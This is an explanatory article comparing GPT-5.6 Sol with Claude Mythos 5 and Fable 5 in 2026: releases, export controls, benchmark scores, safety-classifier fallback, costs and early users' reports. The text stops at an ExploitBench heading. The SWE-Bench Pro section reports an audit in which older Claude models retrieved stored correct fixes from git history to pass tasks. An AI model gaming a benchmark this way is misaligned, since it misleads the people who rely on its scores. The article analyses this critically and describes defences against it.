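# GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5: capabilities, release and the "arms race" coverage of June 2026

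## The two models and the month in which they appeared

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 are large language models that two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, introduced in June 2026. They are trained on a vast body of text to produce text of their own, and can also write and run software, search the web and work through long tasks with little supervision. On 9 June Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend important software, and offered everyone else a version with more safeguards, named Claude Fable 5. On 26 June, at the US government's request, OpenAI released Sol only to a short list of partners; the public got it on 9 July. Part of the press called Sol's launch an escalation of an AI arms race. Both companies have since replaced these models with newer ones, so the scores reported for Sol and Mythos 5 reflect mid-2026.

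OpenAI, founded in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, makes the Claude models. Both companies sell access to their models to the public through apps and subscriptions, and to businesses through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

### What the companies launched

On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, a programme to secure widely used software. Only its members, who included Amazon Web Services (AWS), Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could use Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026), published the same day, describes a model that can find security flaws in software and demonstrate how to exploit them. Nolan (2026) recounts in Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model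 to the public* that Anthropic had at first deemed models of this class too dangerous to release.

Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview on 9 June. In its launch post, Anthropic told existing users to expect comparable or somewhat stronger performance in most cases, at less than half the price. This was a modest upgrade for Glasswing members. The change was bigger for ordinary customers, because Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model they could use.

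Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on capability and safety tests published with the model, describes them as "two configurations" with the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model responds. Fable 5 has extra filters for risky subjects. When a filter catches a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it, which Anthropic calls fallback. Glasswing members use Mythos 5 with the cybersecurity filters off.

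Anthropic uses the names Fable 5 and Mythos 5 somewhat loosely. It also planned to give selected biologists access with the biology and chemistry filters off and the cybersecurity filters still on. The launch post describes this arrangement as a version of Fable 5 in one passage and a version of Mythos 5 in another.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) uses the number 5.6 for a generation of models and the names Sol, Terra and Luna for tiers within it. Sol is the flagship, Terra is the mid-priced model for everyday work, and Luna is the cheapest. The Decoder, a technology news site, remarked that the scheme looks a lot like Claude's, which also has tiers by size and price. Sol, Terra and Luna are separate models of different ability, however, so a result for Terra is weak evidence about Sol. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, a result for Fable 5 is often very good evidence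 about Mythos 5, and most of the comparisons between the two companies depend on that.

The name "GPT-5.6 Sol" has also referred to more than one version of the model. On 6 August OpenAI put an updated Sol into ChatGPT and left the earlier one running in Codex, its coding product, and in ChatGPT Work. The system card for the update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), calls them the July and August versions. The comparison with Mythos 5 concerns the earlier version, from June and July.

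### Terms used in the comparison

People in the field call the most capable current systems *frontier models*. The term has no exact cutoff in ordinary usage, but the US government has set out to define one. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), uses the term "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. Officials are to set the threshold through classified tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models pass it.

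Most claims that one model beats another rest on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, has 89 tasks that a programmer would do by typing commands. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on each task five times and reported an average score of 88%. In this kind of test, the model works as an *agent*, which means it takes an action, receives the result, chooses the next action, and continues without a person directing each step.

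An agent's score can depend on the *harness*, the software that gives the agent its tools and runs it through a test, and on the machines used. The group that maintains the Terminal-Bench leaderboard ran GPT-5.5, OpenAI's previous flagship, in a harness named mini-SWE-agent and got 81%. Anthropic repeated that configuration on its own machines and got 83%. In OpenAI's Codex harness, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4%. The scores that The Decoder reported at Sol's launch put Sol ahead of Mythos 5 on this benchmark by 88.8% to 88%. That lead is smaller than the gap between the two mini-SWE-agent runs of GPT-5.5.

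Models read and write text in *tokens*, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Sol costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost $10 and $50. Tokens also measure how much work a model does, since Sol and Mythos 5 write out their reasoning before they answer. The *reasoning effort* setting controls how long that reasoning may get. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes it as "the amount of thinking a model uses to work through a problem". Sol's highest setting is max. OpenAI also offers an ultra mode, in which several agents (four by default) work on parts of a task at the same time. Scores from that mode are labelled Sol Ultra and aren't directly comparable with scores from one copy of a rival model.

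A *classifier* is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers for signs of danger and can stop the main model from responding. The filters on Fable 5 are classifiers, and OpenAI runs its own on Sol. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards should have blocked. Most jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour.

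System cards are the main source for much of what follows. The developer writes the card and chooses what goes into it. Anthropic's runs to more than 300 pages and credits outside testers for some of the results, but Anthropic's own staff ran most of the evaluations. Anthropic revised the card after publication, on 11 June and again on 25 June. The second revision corrected a summary that had given the risk from the model's own misbehaviour as "low" where the detailed chapter had "very low".

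### Timeline

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing and gives its members Claude Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | The US president signs Executive Order 14409, which calls for a voluntary scheme of early government access to frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members and Claude Fable 5 to the public |
| 12 June | The US government applies export controls to both models, and Anthropic suspends them for all customers |
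| 26 June | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna to a small group of partners |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 to the public, with Mythos 5 still reserved for vetted partners |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases the GPT-5.6 family to the public |

The order of 12 June barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the two models wherever they were, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Although the order did not explicitly require a complete shutdown, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, as it later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

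Mythos 5 returned before Fable 5. On 26 June, the day of OpenAI's preview, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

These dates left outsiders very little time to compare the models. The public had Fable 5 for about three days before the suspension. When OpenAI announced Sol, ordinary customers could use neither Sol nor Fable 5, and they had to wait until 1 July for that to change. Independent testers without special access could not run the two side by side until 9 July. The first news reports therefore mostly compared figures that the two companies had published about their own models. During the preview, *GPT-5.6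 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, could cite only two outside evaluations of the new OpenAI models. One, by the test lab METR, was inconclusive, and the other covered only biology.

### Fable 5 as a stand-in for Mythos 5

The organisations that publish model rankings could not test Mythos 5. Access was limited to Glasswing members and a few evaluators, including METR and the UK AI Security Institute, that Anthropic invited to examine the model before release. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* had no independent result for Mythos 5 to report, so it gave Fable 5's ranking instead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the post for the general release, also includes Fable 5 but not Mythos 5 in its table of professional work.

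The justification for this comes from Anthropic's launch post. According to the company's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performs effectively as Mythos 5 does. The two models have the same weights, so similar performance without fallback is nearly guaranteed. The 95% figure, however, was measured in ordinary customers' sessions during the first days, and the fallback rate in a benchmark depends on the questions it contains.

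Fable 5 is a good substitute for Mythos 5 in much software work. On SWE-bench Pro, which tests repairs to real software projects, Mythos 5 scores 80.3% and Fable 5 scores 80%, according to Anthropic's system card. Both score 85% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests the use of an ordinary computer desktop.

On Terminal-Bench, a safeguard intervened in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over from there. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, against 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 alone. If the uninterrupted attempts went as well as Mythos 5's did on average, the interrupted ones must have scored only about 70%, well below Opus 4.8's average across the whole benchmark. The tasks that look like hacking may also be harder than the rest, or a model that inherits a half-finished job may do worse than one that began it. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but either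 way fallback can lower scores by more than the difference between the two models' headline scores.

The substitution doesn't work at all for cybersecurity. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The company concluded that Fable 5's performance on cyber tasks is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8 and left it out of the cybersecurity results. The substitution works almost as badly for biology and chemistry, because Anthropic set Fable 5 to fall back on most requests in those subjects. OpenAI left Fable 5 out of one genomics comparison in July, saying that it refuses most of the questions.

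Outside testers ran into the same trouble from the other side, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, collects their experiences:

- Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, saw fallback on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. It counted Opus 4.8's answers as part of Fable 5's score.
- Vals AI, another testing company, met refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions and published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 got 93.18% with fallback switched on and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Its score on the company's overall index barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%.
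- The team behind Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks, reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled by itself and 17.6% of those on which Opus 4.8 had stepped in.

Fallback on 8% or 35% of tasks is higher than the "less than 5% of sessions" in the launch post, but doesn't contradict it, because benchmark designers favor hard science and intricate computer work, which the classifiers monitor. The figure for Agents' Last Exam matters particularly because OpenAI opened its July announcement with Sol's 13.1-point lead over Fable 5 on that test. If Fable 5 handed over tasks at a similar rate in the runs OpenAI cites, part of that lead is over Opus 4.8. The lead still fairly describes what a paying customer would have got, but it is a poor measure of Sol against Mythos 5.

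Testers also had to notice when a handover had happened. Anthropic's apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically, and Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, so anyone who read only the answers could miss it. By default, the API returned only a refusal, and testers could either score it as a failure or send the request to Opus 4.8. Two laboratories could therefore publish quite different results for Fable 5 without either making a mistake.

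Anthropic also changed Fable 5's safeguards after launch. At first it responded to requests about building rival AI models by altering Fable 5's abilities as it ran. By 11 June it had replaced that method with fallback. The version that returned on 1 July had a new classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. The weights stayed the same throughout, but scores for Fable 5 from 10 June and 10 July are for slightly different products.

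Sol has a milder form of the same problem. OpenAI measured its cybersecurity abilities with some safeguards reduced, and reserves part of that ability for verified users. The published cybersecurity figures for both Sol and Mythos 5 therefore describe abilities that most customers could not use, and Fable 5 does not help in comparing the two models in this area.

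## Published scores, costs and early users' reports

OpenAI published little about Sol's general abilities at first. Its preview post of 26 June gave results on four tests: Terminal-Bench 2.1, a genomics benchmark named GeneBench, and two cybersecurity tests. Sol looked good on all four, which was to be expected because OpenAI chose which results to announce. The company promised a fuller set later. Terminal-Bench was the only one of the four that let outsiders compare Sol with Mythos 5 on ordinary work.

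OpenAI published a fuller set of scores with the general release on 9 July. Its table covers about 40 tests, including some on which another model outscored Sol. Mythos 5 has scores for only ten of the tests, and only one of those ten is about cybersecurity.

| Test | What the model has to do | Sol | Mythos 5 | Sol's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Programming and system jobs at a command line | 88.8% | 88.0% | +0.8 |
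| BrowseComp | Find obscure facts on the web | 90.4% | 88.0% | +2.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 94.6% | 94.1% | +0.5 |
| BenchCAD | Computer-aided design problems | 70.6% | 38.4% | +32.2 |
| BenchCAD with Python | The same, with the ability to run code | 83.4% | 65.0% | +18.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Make changes to real software projects | 64.6% | 80.3% | −15.7 |
| Toolathlon | Multi-step jobs across many applications | 58.0% | 61.7% | −3.7 |
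| GraphWalks, 256,000 tokens | Trace links through a network described in a very long text | 90.7% | 91.1% | −0.4 |
| GraphWalks, 1 million tokens | The same, in a text about four times as long | 77.1% | 79.4% | −2.3 |

A later version of the post also gives Mythos 5 a score of 66% on HealthBench Professional, a medical test, compared with 60.5% for Sol. But OpenAI warns in a footnote that Anthropic scores this test differently, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

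The same doubt applies, less strongly, to the rest of the table. OpenAI tested Sol itself. Its Mythos 5 figures for Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro match those in Anthropic's system card, and most of its other Mythos 5 figures probably also come from Anthropic, since OpenAI had no ordinary way to use the model. Each company chose its own harness and settings. OpenAI's table lists a Terminal-Bench score of 78.9% for Opus 4.8, while Anthropic reported 82.7%. Six of the nine differences between Sol and Mythos 5 are smaller than that 3.8-point discrepancy.

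The three larger gaps are in the two BenchCAD rows, where Sol leads, and SWE-Bench Pro, where Mythos 5 leads. Access to Python raised Mythos 5's BenchCAD score by 26.6 points and Sol's by only 12.8, so a good part of Sol's lead in the first row disappears when the models can run code. Engineers would normally let a model run code, so the 18.4-point lead with Python is the more practical figure, and it is still large.

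### How much a lead of 0.8 points means

With 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, one task is worth about 1.1 points, so Sol's lead of 0.8 points is less than one task. (A lead can be this small because companies average their scores over repeated runs, five in Anthropic's case.)

As a rule of thumb, a difference between two scores should be about twice its standard error before anyone reads much into it, which here means a lead of 9 or 10 points. This assumes that the 89 tasks are a random sample of all the command-line jobs people might want done. The standard error of a model's score, which is the typical distance between the score and the model's true success rate, is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of tasks. For Mythos 5 this is √(0.88 × 0.12 / 89), or about 3.4 points, and for Sol it is about 3.3. The standard error of the difference is √(3.4²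 + 3.3²), or nearly 5 points.

That is a little too pessimistic. Both models faced the same tasks, so an unusually hard batch would have hurt both, and the true error in the difference is somewhat smaller. If the question is only which model is better at these 89 tasks, rather than at command-line jobs in general, the only error comes from luck between runs. A model that always solves 69 of the tasks and solves each of the other 20 half the time would average 79 of 89, or 88.8%, which is Sol's score. Over five full runs, the standard error of that average would be about 1.1 points. For the difference between two such models it would be about 1.6 points, which is twice Sol's lead.

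Several other leads are also small when counted in questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so half a point is one question. Mythos 5's lead on Toolathlon is four tasks out of 108. But BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so Sol's 2.4-point lead there is about 30 questions, or roughly two standard errors. That is probably more than luck, though a better search tool could have produced it as easily as a better model.

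The 15.7-point gap on SWE-Bench Pro, however, is too large to be explained by luck in the choice of tasks. It amounts to about 115 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. The same formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points for the difference, so the gap is nearly seven times the error.

### Why Sol Ultra is a separate case

OpenAI also reports even higher scores for Sol Ultra, with 91.9% on Terminal-Bench and 92.2% on BrowseComp. In its text, OpenAI credits the BrowseComp record to "GPT-5.6 Sol", but its table lists 92.2% for Ultra and 90.4% for Sol by itself.

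Ultra's four agents raised Sol's score by 3.1 points on Terminal-Bench and 1.8 on BrowseComp. If four copies of Mythos 5 gained as much on Terminal-Bench, they would reach 91.1%, but the table doesn't show how much they would gain. So Ultra's lead over Mythos 5 reflects its use of several agents as well as any advantage Sol has.

When a team of agents works on a task, OpenAI counts only the lead agent's time but adds up every agent's tokens, so Ultra looks quick and costs more. This can be a good bargain for a customer with an urgent job, and it is fair to compare Ultra with whatever else the same money would buy, but that comparison doesn't show which underlying model is better.

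### The dispute over SWE-Bench Pro

In each SWE-Bench Pro task, a model receives a real software project and a description of a change to make, and hidden tests are then run on the result. On 8 July, OpenAI published an audit in which it concluded that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The next day, it published a table in which Sol trailed badly on the benchmark. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models and had early access to Sol, wrote that the poor score "may help explain" the audit's timing.

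Other people, who had no model to defend, had found the same faults in SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI did. The timing of OpenAI's criticism does look convenient, especially since it had recommended the benchmark only in February, when it gave up on an older test in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, written the day after that recommendation, reports an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was that the tests barely checked the requested change. In one task, users were supposed to be able to register without an email address, but both tests supplied one. In another, the tests required a known bug, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly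 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

OpenAI's audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, seems careful. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents with access to the software then examined each of these several times, and a researcher made the final decision, rejecting 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each suspicious task and rejected 249, or 34.1%. The "about 30%" figure lies between these two results.

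OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds. Some tests require details that the description never mentions. Some descriptions omit a requirement that the hidden tests enforce. Other descriptions mislead the model, such as one cited by The Decoder that asks for a single space where the test expects two. These three faults make good solutions fail. In the fourth kind, the tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes.

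The broken tasks may explain why Sol is so far behind. Models evidently pass many of the tasks that OpenAI calls broken, because Mythos 5 scored 80.3%, Fable 5 80% and Mythos Preview 77.8%, while a model that passed none of them could score at most about 70%. Mythos 5's score means about 587 passes. The engineers' count leaves 482 sound tasks, so even if Mythos 5 passed all of them, it must also have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. Sol's 64.6% is 472 passes, which it could have reached without passing any broken tasks.

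(A commenter on the LessWrong post who had audited the whole benchmark thought that 15% to 24% of tasks were truly unsolvable. On that estimate the ceiling is somewhere between 76% and 85%, and Mythos 5 is close to it.)

The faults could account for the whole gap only if the two models did equally well on the sound tasks and Mythos 5 passed 115 more of the 249 broken ones than Sol. That is arithmetically possible, but something would have to explain why Mythos 5 did so much better on the broken tasks. Lax tests aren't enough, because the engineers named them as the main fault in only 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks. Even if Mythos 5 had passed all of those and Sol none, 46 tasks of the gap would remain, and it is hard to see why lax tests would favor one company's model so heavily.

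Unstated requirements are a more promising explanation. A model can meet one by guessing what the project's maintainers wanted, remembering the real fix from its training data, or finding that fix somewhere. Guessing well is arguably a skill that programmers need, but the benchmark is not meant to test whether a model can remember the answer or look it up.

Models could easily look up the correct fix because the standard copies of SWE-Bench Pro tasks included it in their git history, the record of past changes to a software project. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports on an audit by Datacurve, a company that makes a rival benchmark. Datacurve found that older Claude Opus models had read the stored answer in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, published a summary of a talk about these findings. It gives rates of attempts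 to recover the fix, some of which may have failed, of 25% for Opus 4.6, 18% for Opus 4.7, about 1% for Google's Gemini models and zero for GPT models.

Datacurve's audit covered models that came before Mythos 5, and newer models may behave differently. If Mythos 5 read the answer in 12% of tasks and would otherwise have failed all of them, this would account for about 88 passes, or 12 of the 15.7 points. The second assumption is surely too strong, since a model this capable would have solved many of those tasks anyway, so the real effect would be well below 12 points even if the 12% figure were right. Testers can stop models from finding the answers this way. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a set-up that hides the project's history and blocks access to GitHub, where most such projects are hosted, and warns that the official copies of the tasks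 may still expose the answers.

The best clue is DeepSWE, a benchmark that Datacurve made and Artificial Analysis adopted in place of SWE-Bench Pro. DeepLearning.AI's *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* describes it as 113 expert-vetted problems in five programming languages, chosen so that they are unlikely to be in models' training data. On DeepSWE, OpenAI reports 72.7% for Sol and 69.7% for Fable 5, a difference of about three tasks. Of the companies' previous models, Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 69.2% to 59.4% on SWE-Bench Pro but loses to it by 59% to 67% on DeepSWE.

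Anthropic's large lead on SWE-Bench Pro therefore disappears on the most similar test available. This may be because of faults in the older benchmark, DeepSWE's shorter instructions, which make different demands on a model, or the set-up each company used to run the tests. Set-up can change scores a great deal. According to The Decoder, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-5.5 at 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, while OpenAI reports 59.4%, so the two almost certainly ran the test differently. OpenAI's audit is a good reason to distrust the size of the gap, but it doesn't show that Sol is as good as Mythos 5 at repairing software. Scores on only the sound tasks would be much better evidence of how the two compare.

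### Artificial Analysis on Sol and Fable 5

Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, so its comparison doesn't rely on each company's evaluation of its own model. It isn't fully independent of OpenAI, because it evaluated the GPT-5.6 models for the company before their release. It also had to use Fable 5 in place of Mythos 5, with Opus 4.8 answering some of the questions. The figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) and from OpenAI's table, with both models at their highest reasoning effort.

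| Measure | Sol | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (a broad average) | 58.9 | 59.9 |
| Coding Agent Index | 80 | 77.2 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, Elo rating) | 1,748 | 1,760 |
| AA-Briefcase (long office projects), share of requirements met | 42% | 56% |
| AA-Briefcase, quality of analysis (Elo rating) | 1,592 | 1,764 |

The two indexes rank the models in opposite order, and neither lead is large. The Coding Agent Index averages DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench and a set of questions about existing code. Sol came first in all three, tying with xAI's Grok 4.5 on the code questions. Sol ran in OpenAI's Codex and Fable 5 ran in Anthropic's Claude Code, so the index compares each model together with its harness, as customers would use them.

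Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, turn head-to-head judgements into a scale. On the usual scale, a gap of 12 points, as in GDPval-AA, means that judges would prefer Fable 5's work about 52% of the time. A gap of 172 points, as in the analysis half of AA-Briefcase, means about 73%. AA-Briefcase imitates work on a complicated project with many files and requirements, and it is the only test in these results where Fable 5 is well ahead. Sol has the highest presentation rating of any model on AA-Briefcase, so its slides and spreadsheets looked better than Fable 5's, although they contained weaker analysis.

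In *Better Call Sol the Workhorse*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attributes Fable 5's narrow lead over Sol on the Intelligence Index mainly to AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. Fable 5 scored 40 on it and Sol 22, out of a maximum of 100. Artificial Analysis found that Sol gave slightly more correct answers than GPT-5.5 but also made things up more often.

OpenAI's own comparisons with Fable 5 are also mixed. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Sol leads by 89% to 87% on the first three tiers and trails by 83% to 87.8% on the fourth and hardest. The fourth tier has only a few dozen problems, so that gap is about two problems. Sol leads by 43.2% to 35.5% on OpenAI's internal test of management consulting, but nobody outside the company can check that result.

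The first result in OpenAI's announcement, from Agents' Last Exam, is also the oddest. The text gives Sol 53.6 and a lead of 13.1 points over Fable 5, while the table gives Sol 52.7% and Fable 5 40.5%, a lead of 12.2 points. Only Sol's score differs between the two, and the discrepancy is too small to matter much. More importantly, the same row gives Opus 4.8 45.2%, although Fable 5 is supposed to be much stronger than Opus 4.8, the Anthropic model that substitutes for it. The most likely cause is the high refusal rate that the benchmark's makers reported, which would also explain how OpenAI's cheap model, Luna, beat Fable 5 by nearly ten points.

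These index scores mean little outside July 2026, because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing the tests in its indexes. Sol scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, and 47 on version 4.3.2, according to its *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. The Coding Agent Index also no longer includes DeepSWE as of version 2.1, which is described in Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology*. Sol's 80 and Fable 5's 77.2 can be compared with each other, but with very few scores published since.

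### What a task costs

Sol costs half as much per input token as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and three fifths as much per output token. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses.

Artificial Analysis found that Sol cost an average of $1.04 per task on the Intelligence Index and used about 15,000 output tokens per task. At $30 per million, those tokens cost 45 cents. The other 59 cents must have been mostly for input, which adds up when an agent processes its instructions, files and earlier steps again at every turn.

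Now suppose Fable 5 had used exactly the same number of tokens. Its output would have cost 75 cents and its input $1.18, for a total of $1.93. The actual figure was $2.75 per task, according to Mowshowitz. So higher prices account for 89 cents of the difference between the models, and the remaining 82 cents come from Fable 5 using roughly 40% more tokens. (This assumes the same mix of input and output. The two companies also divide text into tokens differently, so 40% more tokens needn't mean 40% more text.)

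By the same calculation, Sol would cost about as much as Fable 5 on a job where it used nearly twice as many tokens. One user whom Mowshowitz quotes complained that Codex kept starting several extra copies of Sol, at high effort, for simple exploration of a codebase, and that the work cost more than with Fable 5.

Reasoning effort affects cost even more. Willison asks every new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and he ran the request on each GPT-5.6 model at each effort level. The cheapest drawing, from Luna with no reasoning, cost 0.71 cents. The most expensive, from Sol at max, cost 48.55 cents, about 68 times as much. Sol's prices are five times Luna's, so the rest of the difference comes from Sol at max using about 14 times as many tokens.

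Sol is cheaper than Fable 5 in all the figures below, but the estimated saving varies with the source and depends heavily on the job and the effort setting. On the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis puts Sol's cost at about a third of Fable 5's, while OpenAI puts it at roughly half. Sol's $1.04 is 38% of Fable 5's $2.75. The saving is smaller on the Coding Agent Index, where Sol's cost is about 40% lower according to Artificial Analysis and about a third lower according to OpenAI. OpenAI also claims that Sol at medium effort beats Fable 5 by 11.4 points on Agents' Last Exam for about a quarter of the cost, although the refusals weaken that comparison too.

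Monthly subscribers face usage limits instead of paying by the token. Anthropic had planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans, citing a shortage of computing capacity, but repeatedly postponed the removal. On 12 July it extended access by another week, allowing subscribers to use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Willison attributed the extension to Sol, which he called "clearly a Fable/Mythos class model".

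### What early users reported

A few people had used both Sol and Fable 5 before Sol's public release. Their reports describe what it was like to work with the models for weeks on their own tasks, which benchmarks mostly don't measure.

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI in the workplace, had early access to Fable 5. His *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (Mollick, 2026) described it as a leap over every model he had used before. A month later he put Sol in the same class. Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure* reports his view that both models "have opened a large gap with the next-best AIs" and that preferring one or the other is a matter of taste.

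Matt Shumer, an investor and software builder, had a much firmer opinion. He got access to Sol on 27 May and ran it day and night for two weeks. One run lasted days and produced an explorable model of Manhattan with working subway lines. When Fable 5 came out, he stopped using Sol almost at once. In *My GPT-5.6 Review*, Shumer (2026) reports that he repeated some of his Sol projects with Fable 5, and that Sol's graphics and three-dimensional work were far worse however long he let it run. He still used Sol to check the code Fable 5 wrote for security flaws, partly because Fable 5 often refuses such work, and he liked OpenAI's more generous usage limits.

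Shumer thinks the published scores are so close because Sol is a smaller model that OpenAI trained very intensively on the kinds of problem that appear in benchmarks. In his view, it does well on those problems, but its performance drops quickly on anything unusual. His claim about its size is a guess based on how the model feels to use. His broader point, that models are trained on problems similar to those in the benchmarks, is plausible and would apply to Anthropic's models too. He chose his own favourite test, building a physics engine from scratch, after seeing Fable 5 do well at it.

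The staff of Every, a company that publishes reviews of AI tools and builds software with them, used Sol for about a month. In *GPT-5.6 Sol*, Parrott describes using Sol for work in which a person stays involved and keeps changing direction, and Fable 5 for large assignments handed over completely. Dan Shipper, Every's chief executive, compared Sol to a Porsche and Fable 5 to a warp drive.

Every also has its own benchmark, in which a model rewrites a messy piece of software as a senior engineer would. Fable 5 scored 90 out of 100 and Sol 56. Sol understood the system, but it added about 12,900 lines of code across four cooperating processes, and the scoring penalises unnecessary complexity. Parrott thinks 56 understates the model's ability. The score is fragile because it rests on one reviewer's judgement of one project, but the unnecessary complexity is a real fault that automatic pass-or-fail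 tests would not catch.

The staff preferred Sol for other tasks. One of them gave Sol and Fable 5 a spreadsheet task involving an email with 46 data files attached. Sol found the email, identified missing information and asked seven questions, each with a suggested answer. Fable 5 asked her to move the files elsewhere first. But she later found a serious calculation error in Sol's work on another set of data.

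Some users rated Sol as highly as Fable 5 or higher. Mitchell Hashimoto, who founded the software company HashiCorp, wrote on X that Sol was faster, planned just as well and in his opinion produced better work overall, according to Platformer. He kept Fable 5 for narrow debugging and performance problems, nearly the reverse of Every's division of work. Peter Gostev, another commentator on AI models, seems to have held a similar view. David Manheim, a researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, named Gostev and Hashimoto among the people who had called Sol as good as Fable 5 but less likely to go beyond its instructions. Manheim himself found that Sol kept stopping and needed repeated prompting to continue. Willison found Sol very competent but no better than Fable 5 at his complex coding tasks.

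Users broadly agreed that both models were well ahead of their predecessors. Most of those who compared them found Sol quicker, and dependable once the task was clear, but trusted Fable 5 more with vague or ambitious tasks that required judgement. This fits the results on AA-Briefcase, where Fable 5 met more of the requirements and produced the better analysis. Many users paid for both, using Fable 5 to make the plan and Sol to carry it out.

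There are several reasons to treat this evidence with caution. OpenAI and Anthropic decided who got early access, and Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) pointed out that many of the warmest reviews of Sol on the eve of its release came from OpenAI's own employees. The round-up in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) relies on a few executives and investors who post a lot on X. Platformer's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The testers knew which model they were using and set different tasks. They also mostly used Sol in Codex and Fable 5 in Claude Code, so a complaint about either model may really be about the app.

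Within days of the release, users noticed that Sol seemed to think for less time than before. An OpenAI employee confirmed that the company had been experimenting with the reasoning effort settings and said it had reversed the change. People who tried Sol while the change was in effect were therefore reviewing a weaker version.

These reports also concern Fable 5 and not Mythos 5, and Mollick tested it on everything except cybersecurity.

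## Tests of cybersecurity ability

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone could abuse, and an exploit is code that abuses it. Defenders look for vulnerabilities so they can fix them, and often write exploits to find out how serious the flaws are. Attackers do much the same work to abuse the flaws, so a model that is good at it helps both.

Both companies cited cybersecurity ability when they restricted their models. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits as a main reason for limiting it to Project Glasswing. The model could find complex flaws, but Anthropic worried more that it could turn flaws into complete attacks. OpenAI cited both Sol's improved capabilities and the government's request as reasons for its phased release. In July, OpenAI added that blocking too much is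 also a security risk, because it stops defenders from testing their own systems while attackers use other models.

### ExploitBench

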